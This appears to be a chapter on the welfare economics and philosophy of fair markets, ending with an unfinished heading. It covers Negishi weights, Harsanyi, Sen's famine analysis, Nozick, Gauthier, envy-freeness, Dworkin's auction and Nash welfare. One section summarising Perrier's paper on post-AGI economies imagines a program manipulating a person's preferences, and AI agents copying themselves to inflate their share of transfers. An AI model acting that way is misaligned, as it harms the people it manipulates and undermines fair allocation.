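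Under Negishi's assumptions, every efficient allocation maximises some weighted sum of people's utilities, even one that gives Ann nearly everything. So saying that a market "maximises a social welfare function" is not in itself praise. The weights show whom the outcome favours, and they come from what people own.

### Ben's need doubles

Now suppose Ben falls ill, and any improvement in his bundle does him twice as much good as before. We represent this by doubling his utility to (2/3) ln b + (4/3) ln w. Until now we have used utility only to rank outcomes, but here we also use it to measure how much good they do.

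A coin now adds twice as much to Ben's utility as before, whether he spends it on bread or wool, so he still spends a third of his budget on bread. Because his demands don't change, the prices and everyone's bundles stay the same.

A planner who adds the two utilities with equal weights does respond. The coefficient on bread is now 2/3 for both Ann and Ben, so each gets 6 units. The coefficient on wool is 1/3 for Ann and 4/3 for Ben, so she gets 2.4 units and he gets 9.6.

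| How the goods are divided | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Market, before or after Ben falls ill | 10.29 bread, 7.2 wool | 1.71 bread, 4.8 wool |
| Equal sum, before | 8 bread, 4 wool | 4 bread, 8 wool |
| Equal sum, after | 6 bread, 2.4 wool | 6 bread, 9.6 wool |

Negishi's theorem still holds after the illness. A coin now adds twice as much to Ben's utility, so the inverse of that amount halves. The weights become 6/7 for Ann and 1/7 for Ben, and Ben's lower weight exactly cancels his greater need.

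The example leaves out some ways need affects a market. Markets respond when one good becomes more urgent than another to the same buyer. A sick man might buy medicine instead of wool, and a thirsty labourer will give up other things for water. Ben might also borrow or work longer hours, if he were well enough. But if he comes to need everything more, relative to Ann, his spending can't show it, because his budget is the same.

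Climate economists have had to choose openly between these two kinds of weight. RICE, a model of the world economy and climate that William Nordhaus helped develop, uses Negishi weights, which count a rich country's welfare more heavily than a poor one's. Its developers wanted a single carbon price everywhere and no transfers between regions, since they thought such transfers politically unrealistic. Lang (2025), in *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World*, ran the model with these weights and then with equal weight for every person's welfare. He compares the first to "one dollar, one vote" and the second, approximately, to "one person, one vote". With equal weights, the best uniform carbon price for 2025 was about 15 per cent higher. When he also let the price differ between regions, total emissions were 21 per cent lower than under Negishi weights.

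In Lang's theory, the result can go either way, depending on who bears the damage and who pays to prevent it. In his simulations Africa mattered most, because it has the highest marginal damages and the fastest-growing population. Negishi weights are right for predicting what a competitive market would do. Using them to recommend a policy requires a separate argument that rich people's welfare should count for more, and it is hard to see what that argument would be.

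### Harsanyi's case for adding up

The planner's rule also needs an argument. In *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk observe that John Stuart Mill, Henry Sidgwick and Richard Hare argued for utilitarianism but took it for granted that one should add people's utilities. The economist John Harsanyi gave an argument for adding them in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955).

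Harsanyi's theorem is about choices under risk. It assumes that every person ranks gambles by expected utility, the average of the possible outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities, and that the planner does the same with a utility function for society. It also assumes that the planner respects unanimity, so that if everyone is indifferent between two gambles, the planner is too, and if everyone prefers one, so does the planner. The planner's utility must then be a weighted sum of the individual utilities. If the planner is also impartial, in that swapping people's positions makes no difference, the weights must be equal, as *Measure of Morality* (2025) sets out.

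An example shows why. Outcome X gives Ann a utility of 4 and Ben 0, Y gives Ann 0 and Ben 4, and Z gives each of them 2. Tossing a coin between X and Y gives each of them an expected utility of 2, so both are indifferent between the toss and Z, and the planner must be too. The planner values the toss at the average of the values of X and Y, so Z must have that same value. The same reasoning applies to other outcomes and odds, and only a weighted sum of the two utilities meets this requirement in every case.

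Harsanyi's own proof contained a mistake, according to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), but several later writers proved the result correctly. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that if Harsanyi's assumptions only nearly hold, the planner's utility is still close to a weighted sum.

The example also shows what many people dislike about the theorem. An impartial planner values X and Y equally, so Z, in which Ann and Ben do equally well, is no better than either. Atkinson (2009), in *Economics as a Moral Science*, quotes Sen's complaint that maximising a sum of utilities is "supremely unconcerned" with how that sum is distributed among people. A defender can answer that the planner adds up utilities rather than goods. Extra goods usually do more for people who have few, which is why the planner gave Ben more than the market did even before he fell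 ill. That answers much of the worry about poverty, but someone who objects to inequality in how well people's lives go will still want to reject one of Harsanyi's assumptions.

Harsanyi's sum also differs from the market's in which preferences it includes. He wanted to count the preferences people would have if they knew all the relevant facts and reasoned carefully, as Qizilbash (2018) explains in *The market, utilitarianism and the corruption argument*, whereas a market counts what buyers want now, even if they are mistaken.

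### Can anyone know that Ben's need has doubled?

The more serious objection is that people's choices don't fix the unit of their utility. Harsanyi's theorem takes each person's utility from their choices between gambles, which show only how the gaps between outcomes compare for that person. If we double all of Ben's utilities, he still takes the same gambles and makes the same purchases, so the planner can't tell from his choices whether to give him 4 loaves or 6.

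The economist Lionel Robbins, writing in 1932, was an influential opponent of the idea that we can meaningfully compare different people's satisfactions. The argument is that we observe our own satisfactions directly but other people's only indirectly. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, replied that we make such comparisons all the time, as when someone who can't use a concert ticket wonders which friend would enjoy it most. He suggested that the same psychological laws determine everyone's satisfactions, and that people differ because of their genes, education and experience. If so, we can estimate what someone else would feel by applying those laws to their characteristics. We know the laws very imperfectly and will often be wrong, especially about people whose background is unlike ours, but he argued that a mistaken judgement can still be meaningful. He conceded that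 some cases might be beyond us, such as whether the admirers of an obscure kind of abstract art really enjoy it as much as they claim.

To add people's utilities, a planner needs a common unit. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, define this unit as a kind of change in people's circumstances that adds the same amount to everyone's utility, whatever their starting circumstances. Money is such a unit if a coin is worth as much to a poor person as to a rich one. The efficiency scores of laboratory markets count a coin the same for everyone, and the example of the builder and the labourer shows why that can be misleading.

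For Ann and Ben before his illness, a proportional increase in both goods fits the definition. Having 10 per cent more bread and wool adds about 0.095 to either person's utility. With this unit, the equal sum gives Ben 4 loaves. But the definition equally allows a unit that matches a 10 per cent increase for Ann with about 5 per cent for Ben, which doubles Ben's utility and gives him 6 loaves. Caradonna and Raines accept that different units will generally rank outcomes differently, and that choosing between them requires further economic or moral judgement. They don't claim that their utilities measure what people feel. Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, goes further and defends a unit of feeling, the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice.

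The objection succeeds against attempts to infer welfare weights from people's choices, but it doesn't make the market's weights neutral. Someone has to get the last drum of water, and if a government refuses to compare the builder's need with the labourer's and lets them bid instead, it lets their wealth decide who gets it.

### Famine without a shortage

A poor person's weight in the market's sum can fall almost to zero. If Ben's endowment shrank to a tenth of a unit of each good, his weight would be just over 1 per cent and the equilibrium would still be efficient. Sen wrote in 1970 that an efficient economy could be "perfectly disgusting", a line that Atkinson quotes.

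Sen later applied a similar idea to hunger. In *Poverty and Famines* (1981) he argued that people can starve even when the total supply of food has hardly fallen, because each household depends on the food it can grow or buy with what its labour and property will fetch. Suppose a village barber cuts hair for ten customers a day at 3 coins each, and rice costs 3 coins a kilo. He can buy 10 kilos a day. In a bad year, all but four of his daily customers put off their haircuts, and buyers from the city push the price of rice up to 6 coins. He can now buy only 2 kilos, even though the district may hold as much rice as before.

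Sen's best-known case is the Bengal famine of 1943. He found that the food supply was not far below that of recent years, but wartime spending had raised the price of rice much faster than the wages of rural labourers. Some later writers think the harvest was worse than his figures implied, but even if they are right, a shortage doesn't explain why labourers starved while people with salaries in Calcutta mostly did not. The farm labourers of Maharashtra faced a milder version of the same problem in 2026, when the drought both took away their work and raised the price of water.

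On Sen's account, sending in food is only one remedy. Paying people for public works can also help, because it lets them bid for food that would otherwise go elsewhere.

### Redistribute first, trade afterwards

Paying the labourers changes who has money but leaves the trading to them. The second welfare theorem makes this a general reply to the complaint about weights. As Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield state the theorem, a society can choose any weights and adjust endowments to match.

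For Ann and the sick Ben, that distribution gives Ann 4 units of each good and Ben 8. The government takes 5 loaves and 5 units of wool from Ann and gives them to Ben. A loaf then sells for 0.8 units of wool, and Ann buys 2 loaves for 1.6 units of wool, which leaves both of them with the amounts the planner wanted.

To work this out, the government had to know what Ann and Ben each owned and liked, and that Ben's need had doubled. Their purchases are evidence of their tastes. The government could ask Ben about his need, but he would gain by answering "double" whether or not it was true, and so would Ann. If it believed them both, it would give each of them 6 units of each good, just as if neither had said anything. Economists have designed schemes that reward people for honestly revealing how much they value a public good such as a park. But as Sen points out in his notes to *The Moral Standing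 of the Market*, those schemes take the starting distribution as given. They were not designed to get the information a government needs to judge what that distribution should be.

In practice governments look for signs of need that are hard to fake, such as a doctor's certificate or the number of children in a household. These signs are imprecise and miss some people in need.

The theorem also requires taxes that nobody can avoid by changing what they do. Suppose a customer will pay Ann 10 coins for an extra day's baking, and she would do it for 7. A flat charge of 4 coins, due whether she bakes or not, doesn't change her decision, so she still bakes. A 40 per cent tax on her earnings would leave her with only 6 coins, so she stays at home. The government then collects nothing from that day, and Ann loses the 3 coins she would have gained. A government could avoid this by charging people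 according to what they are able to earn, but it can't observe ability directly.

So the clean version of the reply fails, because real redistribution loses some efficiency. But redistribution can still be worth that loss. Before Ben's illness, an extra coin adds three times as much utility to him as to Ann, so a planner who weighs them equally should accept a small transfer from Ann to Ben as long as more than a third of it reaches him. After his illness, more than a sixth is enough. The second theorem assumes that nothing is wasted, but economists can try to measure how much a real tax wastes.

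### The theorem with advanced AI in the economy

Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, asks what the second theorem would need in an economy where some of the agents are AI systems more capable than the institutions that govern them. Perrier adds rights to the theorem's list of goods. Some of these are rights for which no quantity of goods could compensate, so a government can't secure them by transferring wealth. It has to assign them and protect them directly. The paper gives seven conditions that must all hold if the usual proof is to work:

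1. Prices can support the desired outcome, which the classical theorem ensures by assuming that people prefer mixtures to extremes.
2. The rule for whose welfare counts stays fixed.
3. Institutions protect the rights that goods can't replace.
4. If an AI system acts on different preferences in different contexts, a stable rule settles which of them count.
5. Nobody can manipulate another agent's preferences between the transfer and the trading, in a way that upsets the outcome and that no price or rule covers.
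6. Prices or rules govern agents that rewrite, copy or merge themselves, wherever this affects the outcome.
7. Institutions can tell the intended outcome from one that merely looks like it.

Ann and Ben can illustrate the fifth condition. Suppose the government has given them 4 and 8 units of each good, and before they trade, a persuasive program convinces Ben that he cares about bread as much as Ann does. Both now want to spend two thirds of their budgets on bread. The price of a loaf rises to 2 units of wool, and neither wants to trade at that price, so Ann keeps her 4 loaves instead of ending up with 6. Correcting the transfer is hard because the program has also changed the preferences by which we would judge whether Ben is better off. Perrier takes this to be the difference between manipulation and an ordinary side effect such as smoke.

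The paper is a preprint with no data. Its conditions are necessary for one standard method of proof, and another method might not need some of them. Several of the difficulties are already familiar, since advertisers change people's tastes and officials often can't verify what they have paid for. The fourth condition matters only if AI systems lack a single consistent set of preferences, which Perrier offers as a hypothesis with some supporting evidence. Copying is a stranger problem, because if each copy of a program counted as a separate individual, a program could increase its share of an equally divided sum by copying itself before the government calculated the transfers.

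Perrier takes no position on whether any AI system has welfare. The second condition requires only that the rule for who counts not change partway through, so an institution that always gave Ben a weight of zero would meet it.

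## In what sense a market can be fair

Before a government moves bread and wool from Ann to Ben, it needs a reason to think that Ann was not entitled to keep all 9 of her units of each. Some philosophers hold that she was entitled to keep them if she acquired them honestly, and that any honest trade afterwards is fair, however unequal the result. Others judge whether a market is fair by the shares people end up with.

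### Nozick and the history of a holding

Robert Nozick set out the best-known theory of the first kind in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). On his account, people are entitled to a thing if they justly acquired it when nobody owned it, or if someone entitled to it chose to transfer it to them. If somebody broke these rules in the past, a principle of rectification requires correcting the injustice. A distribution that came about in this way is just, however much or little each person ends up with.

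Nozick asks readers to start from any distribution they think just, including equal shares. The basketball player Wilt Chamberlain then signs a contract that pays him 25 cents from every ticket. A million people come to watch, and he ends the season with $250,000, far more than anyone else. Every spectator was entitled to the 25 cents and chose to spend it this way. Anyone who thinks the result unjust has to explain how a million just payments produced it. Anyone who wants to restore the original shares has to forbid such payments or keep taking the money back.

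*Ownership Externalities and Nozick's Distributive Justice* (Barrera 2006) describes Nozick's theory as one of just deserts, in which people receive according to what they contribute. But under Nozick's theory, Chamberlain may also keep an inheritance he did nothing to earn, because the person who left it to him was entitled to give it away. Tomasi's *Free Market Fairness* explains that libertarians who regard property rights as absolute may call any outcome of market procedures "distributively just". They mean only that nobody broke the rules in producing it.

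Whether Ann is entitled to her 9 units therefore depends on where they came from. She may keep and trade them if she produced the extra bread and wool herself, but not if her grandfather stole them from Ben's grandfather, even if her later trades were honest. The quantities and prices would be the same in both cases, so we couldn't use them to tell which had happened. In most countries some land titles go back to a conquest, and Nozick says little about how to correct such injustices.

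Nozick also limits what an owner may charge. The owner of the only water hole in a desert may not charge whatever they like, even if theirs became the only one because the others dried up. A well owner in Paithan during the drought was in a similar position. The limit applies less clearly to the tanker drivers of Pune, who compete with one another and bring water from elsewhere.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that the spectators' consent doesn't cover everyone their payments affect. Chamberlain's fortune may give him power over people who never bought a ticket, and their children will start life with less than his. Nozick can answer that these people and their children keep everything they were entitled to, but this assumes that nobody is entitled to a roughly equal start, which is the point in dispute. The example better supports a weaker claim, that free exchange has moral importance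 but other considerations can override it. Gibbard (2009), in *What's Morally Special about Free Exchange?*, describes this as a widespread moderate view. Someone who holds it can accept that there is a moral reason not to tax Chamberlain and tax him anyway.

### Hayek and results that nobody intended

Mulgan (2009) distinguishes two replies to the complaint that markets are unfair. One is that winners deserve their rewards. The other is Hayek's view that justice applies to the rules of exchange but not to the outcomes. Hayek argued in *The Mirage of Social Justice* (1976) that only human conduct can be just or unjust. A late monsoon is a misfortune but not an injustice, because nobody caused it. He thought the same of market incomes, since they result from countless separate choices and nobody intended the overall pattern.

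Hayek's argument does not show that people deserve their wealth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hayek and Knight held that markets reward people for satisfying wants, which has nothing to do with moral value. A driver who fills swimming pools can earn more than one who supplies a clinic, and on Hayek's view neither deserves praise or blame for what they earn.

The argument is weak because people can be responsible for results they foresee and could prevent, even if they don't intend them. The government of Maharashtra can't predict which households will run short when the price of water doubles, but it can predict that farm labourers will be among them. If it could prevent this at a modest cost and leaves the rules unchanged, it has made a decision, and we can ask whether that decision is just. Hayek is right that no driver is to blame for the overall pattern of who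 gets water. The complaint is then against the people who make the rules. Hayek himself accepted that governments could provide a minimum income outside the market.

### Gauthier's market without morality

The philosopher David Gauthier (1982), in *No Need for Morality*, went further and claimed that morality has no role in a perfectly competitive market. He understands morality as an impartial limit on the pursuit of self-interest. We need this limit when people who each pursue their own gain leave everyone worse off than they could be, as when every factory owner saves money by polluting the air they all breathe. This can't happen in a perfect market, because the equilibrium is Pareto efficient. Gauthier concluded that the market's outcome is neither morally right nor morally wrong, and in *Morals by agreement* (1986) he called such a market a "morally free zone".

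Gauthier argued that the market is already impartial, so a moral limit would have nothing to correct. Nobody forces anyone to trade, and no single trader can move the price. Since there are no externalities, nobody gains or loses from a trade they did not choose to join. Each person receives goods equal in value to what they contribute. Any other outcome would make someone worse off, which he thought would favour others at that person's expense.

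He did not offer this argument as a defence of laissez-faire, because real economies are full of externalities. He also did not think it could show that the endowments people start with are fair. Market arrangements, he wrote, are fair "if, but of course only if, they result from fair initial conditions". The argument that any other outcome would favour someone depends heavily on this condition. Moving a loaf from Ann to Ben makes Ann worse off, but it treats her unfairly only if the loaf should have been hers.

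Daniel Hausman's *Are Markets Morally Free Zones?* (1989) answered Gauthier and rejected the idea that markets are morally free zones. One difficulty is the losses people suffer through prices, which Endörfer (2021) calls market harms. Endörfer lists Hausman among the writers who have drawn attention to their troubling implications.

Suppose Ann and Ben each own 6 units of bread and 6 of wool, and trade bread for wool one for one. A newcomer, Carl, arrives with 6 units of wool and Ann's taste for bread. The price of a unit of bread rises from 1 unit of wool to 1.67. Ann ends up with 6.4 units of bread and 5.33 of wool, which she likes as much as 6.02 units of each, down from 6.35 before Carl came. By the same measure, Ben, who sells bread, goes from 6.35 to 7.14. Carl has broken no rule and the new outcome is efficient, but Ann is worse off because of trades between Ben and Carl that she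 had no part in.

Gauthier could reply that in a market of thousands, one Carl would hardly move the price. But a thousand Carls would, and Ann would lose just as much. *The Moral Status of Pecuniary Externalities* reports two recent arguments, one by Endörfer and one by Hayden Wilkinson, that such losses are in some sense morally problematic. Ann's loss doesn't by itself show that anyone has wronged her, since she had no right to the old price and keeping Carl out would have hurt both him and Ben. But her loss does show that even a perfect market affects people through trades they did not choose to join, so Gauthier can't assume otherwise to prove that nobody has a complaint.

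Gauthier raised another problem himself. When the hockey player Wayne Gretzky came to town, arenas that were usually half full sold out, and his salary reflected this. Suppose he would have played for $100,000 and received $1 million. Economists call the other $900,000 rent, a payment above what it takes to bring someone's services to the market. If ten other players had been as good, he would have skated just as well for much less. So the "contribution" that the market pays for depends partly on how scarce a talent is, which is luck for the player. A tax on the rent alone would not stop him playing. Gauthier doubted that this made the market open to moral criticism again, but he left the question as "unfinished business" and admitted that if critics had a case anywhere, it would be here.

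Joseph Heath thinks the checks and balances of commerce permit more self-interested behaviour than would be acceptable in a manager with power over subordinates. But he also thinks Gauthier overstated the case by claiming that markets remove the need for any moral restraint. Heath seems right, partly because a perfect market assumes that nobody steals or lies about the goods. *Just Market Exchanges*, an essay from a libertarian website, adds that an exchange can be free of force and fraud and still be unjust, for instance when one side agrees under duress.

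### Wanting someone else's bundle

Under theories of fair rules, Ben has no complaint about getting 1.71 loaves while Ann gets 10.29, as long as she came by her endowment honestly. Economists who wanted to judge whether the shares were fair had no common unit for comparing Ann's utility with Ben's. Duncan Foley avoided this problem in *Resource Allocation and the Public Sector* (1967) by asking each person to compare only bundles of goods, using their own ranking.

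An allocation is envy-free if nobody would rather have another person's bundle than their own. In symbols, uᵢ(xᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(xⱼ) for every pair of people i and j, where xᵢ is what person i receives and uᵢ is person i's utility. Envy here is a preference and need not involve resentment. Hal Varian's *Equity, Envy, and Efficiency* (1974) calls an allocation fair if it is both envy-free and Pareto efficient. Without the efficiency requirement, giving everyone identical bundles would always count as fair, even if the bundles were empty.

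A competitive market with equal budgets passes both tests. Its outcome is efficient by the first welfare theorem. It is also envy-free. Suppose Ann preferred Ben's bundle to her own. Ben could afford it and their budgets are equal, so Ann could have bought it too. But she bought the best bundle she could afford, so she can't have preferred his.

When Ann and Ben each start with 6 units of bread and 6 of wool, she ends up with 8 bread and 4 wool, and he ends up with 4 bread and 8 wool. She values her bundle as much as 6.35 units of each good and would value his at only 5.04. Ben likewise values his own at 6.35 and hers at 5.04, so neither envies the other. When Ann starts with 9 units of each good and Ben with 3, she ends up with more of both goods than he does. He values his own bundle at 3.41 and would value hers at 8.11, so he envies her. Trade makes both of them better off, but it does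 not remove the envy caused by their unequal budgets.

Equal budgets guarantee that nobody envies anyone, but they aren't necessary when there are only two people. Because Ann's bundle is mostly bread and Ben prefers wool, her budget can exceed his by up to about 26 per cent before he would want to swap bundles. If the market also included people with the full range of tastes between theirs, there would be no such leeway, because someone with almost the same tastes as Ann would envy her if her budget were even slightly larger than theirs.

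Fairness is harder to achieve when people have to work, because nobody can equalise their ability to do it. *A Difficulty in the Concept of Fairness* (Elisha Pazner and David Schmeidler, 1974) showed that when people differ in how much they can produce, and leisure counts as a good, there may be no allocation that is both efficient and envy-free. Efficiency may require the more productive person to work longer. She may then envy the other person's leisure unless she gets extra goods to compensate, but if she does, he may envy her.

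The test also leaves out need. Ben's illness doesn't change how he ranks bundles, so with equal budgets he still wouldn't swap his bundle for Ann's, no matter how much more he would benefit from the goods than she would.

### An auction on a desert island

Ronald Dworkin tried to keep the fairness of equal budgets while dealing with illness and other bad luck. In *What is Equality? Part 2: Equality of Resources* (1981), he imagined shipwreck survivors washed up on an unowned island with plentiful resources. They agree that none of them has a prior claim to anything there.

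One of them could try to divide everything into identical bundles, but some things, such as a milking cow, can't be divided. Even identical bundles can be unfair. Dworkin supposes that the divider trades everything to a neighbouring island for plovers' eggs and old claret, and shares them out equally. Nobody envies anyone else's share, but an islander who hates both has reason to complain that the divider chose goods that suited other people.

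So the islanders hold an auction. Each receives the same number of clamshells, which have no other use, and an auctioneer proposes prices for every item on the island. Anyone can ask for an item to be split into smaller lots. The auctioneer adjusts the prices until everything sells, and the islanders may ask to run the auction again. At the end nobody envies anyone else's purchases, for the same reason as with Ann and Ben. Everyone's tastes have also helped determine what was for sale and at what price. Dworkin saw a price as a measure of what other people give up when someone takes an item. Someone who wants the sunny plot by the stream pays more for it because others want it too.

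Once the islanders start farming and trading, some will end up with more than others. Dworkin separates the results of gambles people chose to take, which he calls option luck, from misfortunes they could not have avoided, which he calls brute luck. A farmer who loses a risky crop has no claim on a neighbour who played safe, but someone who goes blind does have a claim.

Insurance connects the two because it lets people choose how much protection to buy. But some people are born disabled, before they could buy any, so Dworkin asks how much cover people would have bought if they had equal budgets and knew how common a disability was but not who would have it. Suppose one islander in ten will have a certain condition, each has 100 shells, and the average islander would buy cover that pays 50. A fair premium is 5 shells. A government could collect 5 from everyone and pay 50 to each person with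 the condition. Those with the condition would then have 145 shells and everyone else 95. Dworkin treats low earning power similarly, with an income tax in place of the premiums.

This can account for need, which the envy test leaves out. Suppose Ann and Ben have equal budgets and know that one of them will fall ill, with equal odds for each. Any improvement in the sick person's bundle does twice as much good as it would if that person were healthy. If each maximizes expected utility, they will insure so that the sick person's budget is twice the healthy person's, because an extra coin then adds as much utility in sickness as in health. With 12 units of each good to share, the sick person gets 8 of each and the healthy person gets 4, which matches the planner's transfer in the previous section.

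But the economist John Roemer pointed out in the 1980s that the same reasoning can work against the unlucky person. If the illness halved the good that each coin did, someone who maximised expected utility would buy insurance that pays out if they are healthy, leaving the healthy person with 8 and the sick one with 4. Most people do not buy insurance like that, so the problem may be rarer in practice. Still, the fairness of the scheme depends on what people would want from insurance, which a government has to guess because the market has never existed.

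### The product of everyone's utilities

When doubling a person's bundle of goods doubles their utility, the equilibrium of an equal-budget market is also the allocation a planner would choose to maximise the product of everyone's utilities. Economists call this product Nash welfare, after the mathematician John Nash. The equivalence follows from the result, mentioned in the previous section, that the equilibrium maximises the sum of the logarithms of utilities, weighted by budgets. With equal budgets the weights make no difference, and a sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product. Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale published the basic version of the weighted result in 1959, in a paper about betting odds, and Eisenberg later extended it.

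The logarithmic utilities we have used for Ann and Ben don't double when a bundle doubles, so we replace them with scores that do. Ann's score for b loaves and w units of wool is b^(2/3) × w^(1/3), and Ben's is b^(1/3) × w^(2/3). These scores rank bundles in the same order as the utilities. We have already used them to say that a bundle is as good as 6.35 loaves and 6.35 units of wool.

To see why the result holds, suppose somebody has divided the goods so as to maximise the sum of the logarithms of the scores.

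1. An extra unit of bread must add to that sum at the same rate whoever gets it. Otherwise moving a little bread from one person to another would increase the sum. Call this rate the price of bread, and define the price of wool in the same way.
2. When a score doubles with the bundle, increasing every good by 1 per cent increases the score by 1 per cent and its logarithm by about 0.01. So a person's quantities, each multiplied by its price, must add up to exactly 1.
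3. Everyone's bundle therefore costs the same at these prices. If extra units of a good add less and less, each person also has the best bundle they could buy for that amount, so this is a competitive equilibrium with equal budgets.

Extra bread adds value for Ann at a rate of (2/3)/8 and for Ben at a rate of (1/3)/4. Both rates equal 1/12, as do the rates for wool. Each person has 12 units of goods, which cost 1 in total at a price of 1/12 per unit.

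Multiplying two people's scores has an advantage over adding them when nobody knows how to compare the scores. Doubling all of Ben's scores doubles the product for every possible allocation, so the same allocation still has the largest product, but a different one may now have the largest sum. The table compares the market outcome when Ann and Ben start with equal endowments to the outcome when Ben starts with 9 units of each good and Ann with 3.

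| Endowments and scale | Ann's score | Ben's score | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal endowments | 6.35 | 6.35 | 12.7 | 40.3 |
| Ben starts with more | 3.41 | 9.13 | 12.5 | 31.1 |
| Equal endowments, Ben's scores doubled | 6.35 | 12.70 | 19.0 | 80.6 |
| Ben starts with more, his scores doubled | 3.41 | 18.27 | 21.7 | 62.2 |

If we double Ben's scores, the sum favours the outcome in which he has more, but the product still favours equal endowments. Under the product rule, Ben therefore can't get more by claiming that everything matters twice as much to him. The product also doesn't respond when the claim is true, so it is not a benevolent rule in the sense used here. This holds only for multiplying his scores by a constant. Squaring them would shift the maximum in his favour, which is in effect what his illness did in the previous section, where we doubled the logarithms of his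 scores. Eisenberg and Gale's result avoids the issue by specifying which kind of score to use.

### Seats and other things that don't divide

All this assumes goods that people can split as finely as they like. Suppose two students each have 100 points and both want the last seat in a seminar. At any price up to 100 both can afford it, and above that neither can, so no price clears the market. Whoever misses the seat will envy the student who gets it.

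Eric Budish proposed a remedy for course allocation in *The Combinatorial Assignment Problem* (2011). Students report their preferences over whole timetables, and a computer gives them almost equal budgets. If one student has 101 points and the other 100, only the first can afford the seminar at a price of 101, but the one-point difference matters much less for their other courses. The computer then looks for prices at which the students' favourite affordable timetables together fill almost exactly the seats available. Budish proved that some prices keep the mismatch between seats demanded and seats available below a limit that depends on the number of courses and how many each student may take, but not on the number of students. The Wharton business school began using a version of this system in 2013.

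Some envy remains, but Budish showed that when the budgets are close enough, one student's envy of another would end if one particular course were removed from the other's timetable. Economists call this envy-freeness up to one good.

Ioannis Caragiannis, David Kurokawa and colleagues reached the same guarantee without prices in *The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare* (2016). They proved that when each person's utility for a set of items is the sum of their utilities for the individual items, the allocation with the largest product of utilities is both Pareto efficient and envy-free up to one good. Suppose Ann and Ben inherit a bicycle, a radio and a lamp, and each divides 1,000 points among them. Ann gives the bicycle 700, the radio 200 and the lamp 100. Ben gives them 600, 250 and 150. Giving Ann the bicycle and Ben the rest yields the largest product, 700 × 400 = 280,000. Ben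 prefers Ann's share to his own, but he would not if the bicycle were removed from it.

The rule works because, if Ben envied Ann by more than one item's worth, moving a well-chosen item from her to him would increase the product. Maximising the sum doesn't guarantee this. If Ben's scores were three times as high, maximising the sum would give him all three items, while maximising the product would still give Ann the bicycle. But the product rule's guarantee may help little when one item is worth more than all the others. If there is only one drum of water to share, giving it to either person is envy-free up to one good, even though the other gets nothing.

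### Snow shovels after a storm

Buyers have views about fair prices, though most have never heard of envy-freeness. *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1986) reports telephone surveys of randomly selected residents of Toronto and Vancouver, conducted between May 1984 and July 1985. Respondents heard what a firm had done and rated how fair it was. In one case, a hardware shop that had been selling snow shovels for $15 raised the price to $20 the morning after a large snowstorm. Of 107 respondents, 82 per cent thought this unfair.

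Most respondents accepted price rises that passed on higher costs. When a transport mix-up made a grocer pay 30 cents more for each lettuce and he charged customers 30 cents more, 79 per cent found it acceptable. Three quarters accepted a landlord passing on higher costs to a tenant on a fixed income who would have to move out. But 91 per cent thought it unfair for a landlord to raise the rent by an extra $40 a month after learning that the tenant had taken a job nearby and was unlikely to leave.

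Kahneman and colleagues explained this pattern by a principle of dual entitlement. Customers are entitled to the terms they are used to, and a firm is entitled to its usual profit. The firm may raise prices to protect that profit, but it may not increase its profit by imposing a loss on customers. It may keep any savings. When a factory's costs fell by $20 a table and it didn't lower the price, 53 per cent of respondents thought this acceptable. The tanker operators of Pune, who attributed their prices to longer journeys and extra diesel, gave the kind of reason these respondents accepted.

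These judgements show little concern for the poor, as in the tenant's case, and they depend on how a firm presents a price. When a car dealer charged $200 above the list price during a shortage, 71 per cent of respondents called it unfair, but only 42 per cent objected when a dealer removed a $200 discount. The researchers note that past terms of trade count because they are normal, not necessarily because they are just. They offered the rules as a description of public opinion, not as a moral theory. They asked about imaginary firms, and put each question to roughly 100 to 200 people in two Canadian cities.

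The opinions can still affect real markets. If a shop keeps shovels at $15 to avoid offending its customers, the shovels may sell out, and the last one may go to someone who wanted a spare. Respondents also disliked an auction: when a shop found one last popular doll before Christmas and offered it to the highest bidder, 74 per cent thought it unfair. Only 21 per cent thought so when the money would go to UNICEF, although the highest bidder would still get the doll. This suggests that people minded the shop's profit more than the use of price to choose a buyer.

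Defenders of markets often reply that such complaints mistake a signal for a judgement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing about low wages on an economics blog in 2017, argued that many people hold markets to the same standards as human beings. In a small group, a low offer for someone's work can be an insult, so people read a wage of $8 an hour as a verdict on how hard someone works and what they need, when it is a number that balances supply and demand. He did not conclude that the wage is fair. He advised against telling poor families that the market is good or kind, and thought it better to give them money than to interfere with the price. The economist Bryan Caplan answered that prices are both signals and fair, because they rest on mutual consent.

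Yudkowsky is right that a price doesn't measure merit, and Hayek would have agreed. But the survey asked about a shop's action, and somebody at the shop decided to charge $20. We can judge that decision even if we think it makes no sense to judge a market. How far the price signal excuses the decision depends on what the signal achieves. In Beed, high demand brought orders for 25 new tankers. A higher price on the morning after a storm can't bring many more shovels by lunchtime, although it may encourage shops to stock more for the next storm, and it leaves some shovels for people who arrive late. Caplan's appeal to consent covers only the buyers who pay $20, not the people who can't afford to.

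### Which kinds of fairness need an equal start

Suppose Ann earned her 9 units honestly and Ben has only 3. Nozick would find nothing unfair in their trades, and Hayek would object only if the rules favoured one of them. Gauthier's argument requires a fair start but not an equal one, since he thinks people's abilities belong to them. The survey respondents would compare the price of bread with last week's and ask whether the seller's costs had gone up. None of these views requires Ann and Ben to have equal budgets.

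The fairness of shares is more demanding. With budgets of 9 for Ann and 3 for Ben, Ben envies Ann, and their market maximises the product of her utility cubed and his utility. Equal budgets remove the envy and give both utilities the same exponent, and Dworkin's auction begins with equal budgets for this reason. A university can easily give students equal budgets of course points, because it issues the points, they buy only courses, and everyone can receive a new set each term. But people keep the money they earn and pass it on to their children. An economy that started with equal budgets would have unequal ones by the end of the first season, once people had paid to watch players like Chamberlain.

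## Whether fair exchange is enough for those with little to sell

When Ben owned a third as much as Ann, he still gained from trade, because Ann wanted the bread he had to sell. Someone is in a harder position if the people around them can do everything better and want little of what they have. Writers on advanced AI have argued about this case since at least 2009, because they expect everyone to end up in that position.

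### Choosing a country to retire in

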